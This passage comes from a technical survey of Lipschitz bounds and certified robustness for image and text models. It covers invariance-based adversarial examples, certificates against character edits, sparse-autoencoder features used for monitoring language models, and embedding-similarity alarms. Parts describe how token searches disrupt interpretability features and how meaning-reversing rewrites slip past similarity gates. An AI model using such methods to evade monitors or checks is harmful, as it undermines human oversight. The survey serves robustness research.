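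The result shows that distances within a data set overstate how far apart images with different meanings can be. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are nearly seven times this attack radius apart. Yet about 7% of the test images seem to have lost their meaning within the radius, because the attack can produce images that nobody has photographed. A change of 8/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, roughly four times the largest LipNeXt radius on CIFAR-10. Networks trained against attacks have already reached this range, but certified radii have not.

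A radius below ε* also does not guarantee good behaviour on changes larger than that radius. In the MNIST experiments, even models trained against changes of less than 0.1 matched people's labels less often than an undefended model did when the digits had changed by 0.3 or 0.4. The dilemma does not predict this result, which suggests that training for robustness can lead a model to use the wrong features even at radii well below the point where errors become unavoidable.

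### Attempts to reduce both failures

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added 500 altered digits, labeled by ten people, to the training data. They tested the networks on 100 ordinary attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 and on the hand-made digits from the 2020 study.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks | Digits with a new meaning |
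|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against ordinary attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training against ordinary attacks and altered digits at the same time recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on digits with a new meaning, but lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks by about ten points. When the altered digits instead came only after training against ordinary attacks, accuracy under those attacks fell to 52.1%.

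Evidence from larger networks is mixed. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) took an ImageNet photograph of, say, a goose and changed it in small steps to be more like another, such as one of a terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would most affect the network's confidence in "goose". The final images looked like the terrier, but the network still classified them as a goose with high confidence.

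The result is an invariance failure relative to the goose and an ordinary adversarial example relative to the terrier, since a slightly altered terrier gets the wrong answer. For a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from the target photographs by a root-mean-square amount of 0.008 per colour value. For a version trained against attacks, the difference was 0.029, so the copies that fooled it were less faithful. However, the trained version was also confident over more of the space between the images. Its average confidence in the starting class, measured across triangles between the starting photograph and two final images, was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the standard network. For DeiT-S, a small transformer, training against attacks instead lowered this average from 0.68 to 0.59.

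Training against attacks helped in a test of internal activations. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image. When they matched late layers of standard networks, people could rarely recognise the resulting image. People recognised it significantly more often if the network had been trained against attacks, though still less often than natural images. Training with random noise did not have this effect.

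These results are compatible with the MNIST experiments, which tested final answers within a fixed distance of a real digit. Feather and colleagues tested hidden activations and put no limit on the distance. Among 25 networks trained against attacks, they found no significant correlation between robustness and how recognisable the matched images were, so the benefit seems to come from something in the training other than the robustness it produces.

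### A lower bound on distances

An upper bound on slope lets an encoder bring any two inputs together. One proposed remedy adds a lower bound, making the encoder bi-Lipschitz:

a · d(x, y) ≤ ‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ L · d(x, y), with a greater than zero.

Two inputs at least m/a apart are then guaranteed to have representations at least m apart. The distance m/L from the start of this section is only the minimum needed for such a separation to be possible.

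Researchers use this idea mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs, which a classifier should flag instead of labelling with confidence. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes an obstacle called feature collapse, in which an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as its training data, so a detector that uses the representation cannot tell the two apart. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that test accuracy does not reveal feature collapse, because two networks can classify equally well when only one of them has collapsed.

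Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) in 2020. It stores one central point per class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its representation is far from all of them. During training, a penalty pushes the gradient of the summed class scores towards a fixed length at each training image, which discourages the scores from changing too sharply or too little as the input changes. This does not prove a lower bound, because a gradient of the right length only shows that the scores respond to a change in one direction, and they may ignore changes in every other direction.

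SNGP, the method from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation*, builds the bound into residual layers of the form h(x) = x + g(x). If g has slope at most c, and c is below 1, then g can cancel at most a fraction c of any input change, so

(1 − c) · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − y‖.

The head is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The bounds weaken with depth because they multiply across layers. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, a distance may shrink to about a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold.

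Tests show limited benefits. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) combined DUQ with a network whose upper and lower bounds the designer sets directly. After training on small images of clothing, this version was better than plain DUQ at recognising digits and letters as unfamiliar. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on some simple tasks but made no significant difference on more complex ones.

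A detector can also work on an encoder without a lower bound, but it may fail on inputs designed to evade it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed CIFAR-10 images by a Euclidean distance of about 16 without changing a classifier's answer or its near-total confidence. A second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the images. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of them, while one that measured distance from the training data in the representation flagged them all. That detector also failed when Borji designed the changes to evade it. Many of these images would not count as invariance failures under the definition from 2020, because they became hard to recognise instead of turning into another class.

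### Irrelevant differences

A lower bound based on pixel distance preserves irrelevant differences along with important ones. If a is 0.5 and L is 1, replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple must move the representation by 9.5 to 19. The harmless noise has the same length, so the same bounds apply and the encoder can no longer filter it out.

The same problem arises for any choice of a and L. Let ε be the largest distance between inputs with the same meaning, and η the smallest distance between inputs with different meanings. Representations with the same meaning can be up to Lε apart, while those with different meanings are only certain to be aη apart. To guarantee that the second distance is larger, we need

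η/ε > L/a.

Since L is at least as large as a, η must be larger than ε. Even an encoder that preserves every distance cannot provide the guarantee if harmless changes are as large as changes of meaning under the chosen distance. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) says the distance between representations should follow the semantic distance between inputs, but pixel distance does not measure semantic distance.

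The encoder x1 from the two-coordinate example gives the correct answer for every input, but it violates every positive lower bound because it discards x2. An encoder that kept both coordinates could satisfy such a bound, and a linear head could then give x2 zero weight. The output of a head or detector that measures distance between whole representations would still depend on x2. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* reports a similar effect, in which forcing the network to encode colour lowered performance on coloured digits after training on plain ones.

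Most encoders cannot satisfy a lower bound for all inputs, because their representations contain fewer numbers than their inputs. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous function from a space to one with fewer dimensions must send two different points to the same output. The bound can therefore hold only for a restricted set of inputs, such as realistic photographs.

A classifier can also miss a change in meaning when its encoder gives every input a different output, if the head doesn't use the part of the output that changed. The invertible network from 2018 gave every image a different output vector, but it gave entirely different images identical class probabilities because its head used only 1,000 of the numbers in that vector.

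## Does the argument work for text and language models?

The argument is harder to apply to text than to images. There is no natural distance between texts, and the usual substitute, the number of edits, tracks meaning poorly. Inserting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original. Researchers have certified small text classifiers as robust to a few character edits, but the Lipschitz bounds behind those certificates do not extend to the transformers used in most language systems.

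### Distances between texts

An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest change to a text is one character or one token (the unit a language model reads, usually a word or part of one). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* points out that the usual Lipschitz constant, which is defined for vectors of real numbers, therefore does not apply directly to text. An engineer can instead state the bound in terms of edits or token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for its tokens.

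Any encoder whose representations have length 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 with respect to edit distance, because two different texts are at least one edit apart and their representations are at most 2 apart. This holds even if the encoder contains attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant over real vectors. But the bound is useful only if it is small compared with the margin, because a certified radius of less than one edit covers only the original text.

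The bound has the same form for token embeddings as for images, but most points near a text's vectors do not correspond to any text. If the nearest other token is 1.2 away, a certificate of radius 0.5 covers no text except the original. Inserting a word also shifts every later word by one position, so a distance that compares the two texts position by position is large.

### A negation and a paraphrase

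Inserting one word into "The drug is safe for children" gives "The drug is not safe for children", which means the opposite. "Kids can take this medicine without harm" means nearly the same as the original but shares no words with it, so it is seven word edits away (six replacements and one insertion).

The four premises from the first section require inputs with different meanings to be more than twice as far apart as any two inputs with the same meaning. Here the paraphrase is 7 edits from the original sentence, so the negation would have to be more than 14 edits away, but it is only 1. An encoder with slope L over word edits must place the original and its negation within L of each other, but may place the paraphrase up to 7L away. A certificate covering the paraphrase would also cover the negation, so the classifier would provably give both the same answer.

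The pair is also a problem for the sparse-autoencoder study by Li and colleagues, which assumes that the change in meaning always lies between c₁ and c₂ times the number of edits. If the negation changes the meaning 100 times as much as the paraphrase does, c₂ must be at least 700 times c₁. With bounds that far apart, the number of edits is a poor measure of the change in meaning.

Such pairs are common. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) explains that people usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word, but restate it by replacing most of its words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. On a set of short instructions, the overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

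Counting characters instead of words does not help. Changing one letter turns "The road is now safe" into "The road is not safe".

### Certificates over character edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gave the first method for bounding how much a convolutional text classifier's output can change per single-character edit. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other. This distance is defined only for characters, but the network's later layers process sequences of vectors, so the layer-by-layer proof needs a distance that works for both.

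They used the ERP distance, which is the smallest total change that turns one sequence of vectors into another. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. For example, the distance from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 2) is 1, because deleting the 1 is enough. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a vector's length is its largest entry, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

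The proof bounds how much each step of the classifier can enlarge this distance:

1. The first step replaces each character with a learned vector. One edit then costs at most M(E), which is either the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer combines q neighbouring vectors at a time, using one matrix for each position in the window. Each input vector affects up to q outputs, so the layer multiplies the distance by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of the q matrices. The ReLU that follows does not increase the distance.
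3. The network adds up the vectors from all positions. Inserting a vector changes the sum by no more than its length, so this step does not increase the distance either.
4. The head compares answers i and j using the difference between their weight rows, as in the earlier derivation.

With one convolutional layer and Euclidean lengths, the gap between the two scores changes by at most

G_ij = ‖w_i − w_j‖ · M(K) · M(E)

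per edit. The certified radius follows as before, but is rounded down to a whole number. With G = 1, a gap of 2.7 certifies two edits, and a gap of 0.9 certifies none. During training, the method divides each layer's output by its bound, which keeps the slope at or below 1. Afterwards, one pass through the network gives both the answer and its radius.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested networks with a single convolutional layer on four data sets, measuring vector lengths in three ways. For each data set, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The exhaustive check runs the network on every text one edit away, while the attack searches for a damaging change of up to two edits. The Fake-News figures come from 50 texts, and the others come from up to 1,000.

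| Data | Unaltered | Exhaustive check, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

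The certificates are fast to compute. An AG-News text can have more than 85,000 variants one edit away, and checking them all took about 29 seconds per text, while computing the certificate took 0.01 seconds. The certificates are also loose, except on Fake-News. On SST-2, 45.2% of texts were classified correctly and remained so after any one edit, but the certificate proved this for only 18.7%. In a larger test on 1,000 Fake-News texts, certified accuracy fell from 88.9% at one edit to 38.5% at four and 4.3% at ten.

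Bounding the slope also lowered accuracy a lot. On held-out SST-2 texts, networks trained with slope 1 were 63 to 67% accurate, compared with 86 to 89% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Always giving the more common answer would score 55.7%. Replacing the fixed bound with a strong penalty on the slope produced a network with 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy at one edit. The slope-1 networks had only 7 to 11% certified accuracy, but the penalised network did better only because it gave nearly every text the same answer. The constant encoder in the two-coordinate example had the same advantage.

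Longer texts were easier to certify. On SST-2, certified texts averaged 127 characters, while the others averaged 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design may also contribute. It adds up evidence from every position, so the margin can grow with length while the effect of one edit stays bounded.

The exhaustive check counts any changed answer as an error, even when the edit changes the meaning, as in the road example. If a task depends on whether the road is safe, a correct classifier must give those two sentences different answers, so neither can have a certified radius of one.

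The method does not cover transformers. Attention is one obstacle, and the tokenizer is another. The tokenizer groups characters into tokens before they reach the network, so changing one letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, and nobody has bounded the Lipschitz constant of that step. Even in convolutional networks, adding layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy.

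Randomised smoothing also avoids having to bound the network's own slope for text. The program deletes random tokens from each copy instead of adding noise. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses only deletions but also certifies against insertions and replacements. Suppose the program deletes each token with 90% probability. An edit then matters only in the 10% of copies that keep the edited token, so it shifts an answer's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. Three edits shift it by at most 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 points, so an answer with 80% of the votes keeps its majority.

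Like other smoothing methods, this one works with any classifier, including a transformer. The same calculation also applies to edits that reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" can change the vote shares by at most 10 percentage points, because 90% of the copies lose the word again.

### Certificates at a hidden layer

Some certificates for transformers start partway through the network, where the remaining layers have a simple slope bound. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, correct a transformer's mistakes on chosen texts by changing the weights of the layer just before the classification head. Everything before that layer stays fixed and turns a text x into a vector v(x) of 768 numbers. For each corrected text, they prove that the answer stays the same if v(x) moves by no more than

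R = margin / (2 · ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖),

where W is the changed layer's weight matrix and W_c is the head's. The proof follows the same steps as for images, but the radius is a distance between hidden vectors, not between texts.

On SST-2, the average radius was 0.222 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, and 0.020 for the larger BERT. For 0.222 to guarantee anything about one edit, we would need proof that no single edit moves v(x) by more than that. Hsu and colleagues do not prove this, and their formula does not cover the earlier layers. An engineer could run those layers on every text one edit away and measure how far v(x) moves, but running the last two layers as well would show directly whether the answer changes.

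When the hidden vector was moved in random directions, answers first changed at 25 to 400 times the certified radius. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the repaired texts are much more robust than the guarantee shows. But random movements can easily miss the worst direction, and the tests do not show how far real edits move the vector.

Hsu and colleagues also tested the repaired models on altered texts they had not used for the repair. For DistilBERT on SST-2, accuracy on these texts rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 98.2% to 91.4%. On RTE, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, accuracy on altered texts rose only from 37.4% to 44.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers. The repair helped against real edits on one task, but the evidence for this comes from testing rather than the certificate.

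### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations h from inside a language model and turns it into a much longer vector z in which most entries are zero. Researchers label each entry, called a feature, with the concept that seems to activate it. The encoder computes

z = φ(W h + b),

where W is a learned matrix, b is a vector of constants and φ sets most entries to zero. If these features are to help people monitor a model, they should stay stable when the meaning does.

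With ReLU as φ, the encoder's slope is at most the spectral norm of W, as *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. Two other choices have no Lipschitz constant because their output jumps:

- JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.999 gives 0 and an input of 2.001 gives 2.001, so the output moves about 1,000 times as far as the input. Values closer to the threshold make this ratio as large as one likes.
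- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. With K = 1, the pair (1.001, 1) becomes (1.001, 0), while (1, 1.001) becomes (0, 1.001). This ratio is also about 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two values approach each other.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) states that JumpReLU violates the Lipschitz condition that the paper's theory requires, but uses it in experiments because it works well. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, as the state of the art, so the most effective designs lack a slope bound.

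*Feature Starvation* proposes a sparse autoencoder with a more stable target. It adds a squared penalty with weight λ₂ to the training objective, which limits the slope of the ideal features to 1/(2√(2λ₂)), or 1 when λ₂ = 0.125. This bound covers only the step from h to the features. The language model that produces h has no comparable bound, so a text edit can move h a long way, which can move the features a long way too.

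Li and colleagues measured how much a sparse autoencoder's features change when one token of the text changes. They used texts of about 5 to 30 tokens and autoencoders for the language models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. Their main measure was the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. In one test, they replaced a token or added one at the end, searching for the token that would change the features most. In another, they searched for the token that would make the features most similar to those of an unrelated text.

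On the largest autoencoder for Gemma2-9B, the first search left an overlap of only about 20 to 30% with the original text's features. The second search nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's features. When the aim was to switch individual features on or off, the search could change more than 60% of them, and about 90% of attempts to switch one off succeeded. It consistently failed to activate the features that were least active at the start, probably because many of them never activate for any text.

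The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the language model's activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful or had positive sentiment. After the token changes, the share of texts in which this classifier missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the changes do not substantially alter the model's internal representations, but the test supports only the narrower claim that one broad property remained detectable. The activations may still have moved far in other directions, so the result does not show how much of the instability comes from the autoencoder and how much from the language model.

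A token chosen by such a search can also change what a short text is about, in which case the features should change too. Li and colleagues' synonym test avoids most of this problem. They asked another language model to replace one word with a synonym, in 50 ways per text, without trying to disrupt the features. The overlap with the original features fell to between 66% and 73%, so even ordinary rewording replaced about three in ten of the most active features. None of the individual features they had selected switched on or off.

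A feature's distance from the cut-off may explain why some features survive. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) defines a TopK feature's margin as its value minus the Kth largest value among the other features, so the feature is active when its margin is positive. In a public JumpReLU autoencoder, where the margin is the distance to the threshold, paraphrasing switched off 61.8% of the active features closest to the threshold and 1.5% of those farthest from it. Li and colleagues selected features with very high or very low values, which would tend to have large margins.

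### Negation and paraphrase in sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Many systems treat a high cosine similarity between two embeddings as a sign that the texts mean the same thing. Several recent tests check this assumption.

In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) kept the number of edits equal by inserting one word into a sentence, either "not" or an article such as "the", and compared how far the embedding moved. A model trained on Dutch separated the two kinds of change almost completely on short Dutch descriptions of job skills. With FastText, an older method, "not" moved the embedding less than an article did. They inserted the words at random positions, so many of the sentences were ungrammatical, and some of those with "not" may not have meant the opposite of the original.

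Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, base a measure of similarity on the Lipschitz inequality. For two texts with the same number of tokens, they compute

DDR = (largest distance between matching tokens before the model) / (largest distance between matching tokens after the model).

All the vectors have length 1. The DDR of a pair is the inverse of the factor by which the model stretches the distance, so if the model has slope L in these distances, every pair has a DDR of at least 1/L. Qureshi and colleagues expected a model to stretch harmless changes less than changes that damage the meaning. The slope can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of change, because it is only the largest stretch.

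They replaced one to three words in 500 passages from two books, using either synonyms or random words. With one word replaced, the DDR scores for the two kinds of change differed by about 0.62 on average, while the cosine similarities of the averaged token vectors differed by only 0.00006. These differences cannot be compared directly because the two scores use different scales, but correlations can. Across passages, the correlation between synonym and random-word scores was 0.47 for DDR and 0.50 for the cosine similarity of the final token's vector. With two words replaced, these correlations rose to 0.65 and 0.92, which suggests that DDR keeps the two kinds of change more distinct. DDR also includes the distance between the swapped words before the model processes them, so some of the separation may come from the words alone.

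DDR does not settle the question for negation and paraphrase, because the measure requires sequences with the same number of tokens. Inserting "not" changes that number, as do most free paraphrases.

A sentence's embedding is often as close to that of its negation as to that of a harmless rewording, or closer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which adding two harmless words to a long sentence leaves a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of the versions raises the similarity to 0.98. In the two audio–language models tested in *The Sound of Absence* (2026), the text embedding of a negated query was at least as close to that of its affirmative version as to that of a paraphrase with the same meaning.

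Frias ran the most careful test, using nine versions of sentence encoders. Natural reversals moved the embedding less than full restatements did in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But the restatements also changed many more words, so Frias ran a second test in which reversals and faithful rewrites overlapped equally with the original. In that test, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

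So the encoders' similarity scores do reflect meaning, but differences in wording can hide its effect. When word overlap was equal, the two best encoders scored a randomly chosen paraphrase higher than a randomly chosen reversal 79 to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder in a system already in use did no better than guessing on the matched test overall. Each group contained only ten pairs per task, so the figures for individual encoders are imprecise.

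The system in use compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.9608, which is a distance of 0.28 for vectors of length 1. A threshold high enough to catch this rewrite would also have rejected some faithful ones, because their similarities went as low as 0.869.

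Negation can move embeddings in a consistent direction, so a head that uses this direction could detect negation even when the overall distance is small. In a vision–language model studied in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, and the movements for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62.

Training such a reader on one set of texts does not ensure that it works on another. Frias added word overlap as a second input to the alarm. The alarm's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was then 75.0% on the first set of rewrites and 53.3% on a set written separately. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets.

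## Can the assumption about meaning be written into the bound itself?

An engineer can measure an encoder's slope against a distance in meaning instead of a pixel or edit distance. A bound on that slope directly implies that inputs with similar meanings get similar encodings. But the usual proofs of a slope bound no longer apply, because they concern the numbers in an input, not its meaning. The hard part is defining a distance in meaning and checking that the encoder satisfies the bound under it.

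### A slope bound in terms of meaning

Let m(x, y) be a distance in meaning that is zero when x and y mean the same. An encoder with slope at most L in this distance satisfies

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ L · m(x, y).

If y is a paraphrase of x, the right side is zero, so the two texts have the same representation and any head gives them the same answer. The argument no longer needs the nearness premise. But for paraphrases, the inequality is just the claim that their representations are identical, which is stronger than the original argument's conclusion.

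The layer-by-layer proof cannot supply such a bound. It limits movement relative to pixel distance, so we would also need a constant c such that ‖x − y‖ ≤ c · m(x, y) for every pair of images. That is the nearness premise in another form, and no finite c exists if two different images can have the same meaning. If we set the meaning distance for a one-pixel shift at 0.01 instead of zero, c must be at least 980, because the shift moves the black-and-white image from the section on nearness by 9.8 in pixel distance. For an encoder with a pixel slope of 1, the proven bound in terms of meaning is then at least 980.

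Under the bounded-activation-change assumption, the argument doesn't depend on the encoder's slope or on how close the inputs are, so we only need to check that the head gives the same answer for all activations within the assumed distance δ. Stating the assumption explicitly is still useful because people can then test the encoder and the head separately.

Using the encoder itself to define the distance would make the bound empty. If m(x, y) is ‖E(x) − E(y)‖, every encoder has a slope of at most 1, including the encoder x2 from the two-coordinate example, whose output is unrelated to the meaning.

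### Why a perfect distance solves the task

Tramèr and colleagues give a short, two-part proof that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

Suppose we have an aligned distance, which puts every input closer to all inputs with its own label than to any with another label. A nearest-neighbour rule then needs only one correctly labelled example of each class, or ten images for MNIST, to classify every input correctly. The rule gives each new input the label of the nearest stored example, and alignment guarantees that this example has the same label as the input.

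Conversely, if we have a perfect classifier f, we can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Every input is then at distance 0 from its own class and 1 from all others, so the distance is aligned. An encoder with any finite slope in this distance must send all images of a given digit to a single point. If different digits go to different points, the encoder has already solved the task.

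The result concerns a distance that is right for every input, but an approximate one may be easier to find and still help. If the distance puts each of the nine wrong examples closer than the right one for at most 1% of inputs, the nearest-neighbour rule makes errors on at most 9% of inputs. We can also know that two inputs match without knowing their label. For example, a photograph and a slightly rotated copy show the same object, whatever that object is.

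A distance that suits one task may fail for another. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare "I am happy" with "I am sad", which have the same structure but opposite sentiment. The two sentences should be close together for a task about structure but far apart for one about sentiment.

### Similarity from a second model

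A separate model can supply the distance. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines the distance between two images as ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖, where S is an encoder other than the one under test. For S it uses DINOv2, which turns each image into 384 numbers. A classifier violates robustness if it gives different answers to two images within a chosen distance ε of each other.

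The tool Clemont runs alongside a classifier in use and stores every input with its answer. For each new input, it searches for stored inputs that lie within ε but received a different answer. If there are any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a person to examine. Clemont doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, so it also works with networks of more than 350 million parameters, which are too large for most verification programs.

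One correct alarm proves that the classifier is not robust on all inputs, but a run without alarms does not prove that it is, because a violating pair may not have come up yet.

On deliberately corrupted photographs, the rate of violations usually fell as the corruption became more severe, except when the corruption changed the contrast. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heavier corruption moved the images further apart in DINOv2's representation, so they no longer counted as similar. A person might still recognise the object in both images. The falling rate is therefore not evidence that the classifier coped better with severe corruption.

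An attacker could avoid an alarm by altering an image so that DINOv2's representation changes along with the classifier's answer. The experiments include no attack on DINOv2 itself. The similarity measure DreamSim lost almost all of its agreement with human judgments under attack. Bounding the similarity model's slope, as in LipSim, limits the effect of small pixel changes, but the model still has to learn from people which larger changes matter.

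### Similarity set by people or institutions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use a Lipschitz condition to define fair treatment. Their classifier gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, such as which credit card offer to show. It is fair if every two people satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different the two people are for the task, and D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance of seeing an offer, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Any later step that uses only the outcome preserves this guarantee.

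Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose d, and they want it to be public and open to revision. The business can then use a linear program to find the classifier that best serves its aims within these limits. Giving everyone the same distribution always satisfies the condition, just as a constant encoder satisfies any slope bound.

The circularity is harmless here because the bound is a rule the program enforces, not a prediction about an existing classifier. Whether d is right remains an open question, since the method works equally well with a bad d. Dwork and colleagues call access to the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also discusses where the metric should come from and mentions Ilvento's proposal to involve a human arbiter.

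Even an apparently objective metric can be unfair. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) gives the example of credit scores, which may reflect past discrimination. The number of comparisons is also a problem, since a thousand people form 499,500 pairs and a panel of experts can judge only a small fraction of them.

### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues avoid input distance altogether. Their measure, knowledge continuity, compares differences in loss, meaning how wrong the model's answers are, with distances in one of the model's hidden layers. For an input x with true label y, the volatility at layer k is

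σ_k(x, y) = average over (x′, y′) of |loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / d_k(x, x′),

where (x′, y′) is a random labelled example and d_k is the distance between the two hidden representations. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at layer k if its average volatility over the data is below ε. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this is an average ratio and not the largest one.

The measure can detect some invariance failures because the loss depends on the true label. If a model places a sentence and its negation close together and gets only one of them right, the pair's ratio is large. But a model that is equally wrong on every input has zero volatility. As with the slope, rescaling a hidden layer and undoing this in the next layer changes ε without changing any answer. Sun and colleagues prove that if the hidden distance between any two different inputs is 1, accurate models can have an arbitrarily small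 ε. They acknowledge that such choices make robustness trivial.

A small average ratio does limit how many pairs can be close in the hidden layer but have very different losses. If two inputs lie within δ of each other in that layer and their losses differ by more than η, the ratio of loss difference to distance exceeds η/δ. Since the average ratio is below ε, such pairs make up less than εδ/η of all random pairs. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, that is 10%. But if only 5% of pairs are within δ of each other, all of them could still differ in loss by more than η.

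Sun and colleagues' theorem makes a stronger claim about inputs whose hidden representations lie within δ of a chosen set A of examples. It limits the probability that such an input's loss differs from others by more than η on average. When hidden distances have no upper limit, the bound is

εδ / (η · (1 − P(A))),

where P(A) is the share of the data in A.

A counterexample shows that this bound can fail. Suppose the hidden representations form two tight clusters 10 apart, each with half of the data, and the model's loss is 0 in one cluster and 1 in the other. Half of random pairs have a ratio of 0.1 and the rest have a ratio of zero, so the average is 0.05 and we can take ε = 0.1. Let A contain half of each cluster. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the theorem gives a limit of 5%. But every input is close to some member of A, and its loss differs from those of A's members by 0.5 on average, so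 the true figure is 100%. The proof fails because it assumes that an input close to one member of A is close to all of them.

Even a corrected theorem would not give a worst-case guarantee. Sun and colleagues describe knowledge continuity as a statistical property that ignores atypical inputs, the ones an attacker looks for. The distance δ is also measured inside the model, so the theorem does not show how far a given edit moves a text.

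The idea worked better as a training method. For each batch of training data, Sun and colleagues picked a hidden layer at random, estimated its volatility and added a multiple of that estimate to the loss. The table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews with and without this penalty. TextFooler and BA are both attacks on texts; TextFooler replaces words with similar ones.

| Model | Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | BA |
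|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 93.6% | 47.9% | 45.2% |
| BERT | with penalty | 94.8% | 75.1% | 84.9% |
| GPT-2 | ordinary | 93.6% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-2 | with penalty | 94.9% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| T5 | ordinary | 93.7% | 53.9% | 39.3% |
| T5 | with penalty | 94.9% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

The penalty raised accuracy under attack by 24 to 52 percentage points without lowering ordinary accuracy. The researchers favoured layers whose volatility had best predicted TextFooler's success, so the result for that attack is not fully independent. On ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, most gains were under 3.5 points, and in one case accuracy fell.

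Average volatility also explained 35% of the variation in how often TextFooler fooled different models, but this correlation of about 0.59 is not statistically significant for the seven models tested.

### Declared lists of edits

Koomullil replaces the general idea of meaning with two finite lists for each text. The harmless list contains edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms, and the harmful list contains edits that change it, such as negations and swapped names. Let R_inv be the largest distance the representation moves under any harmless edit, and R_sig the smallest distance it moves under any harmful one. The selective gap is

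Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv².

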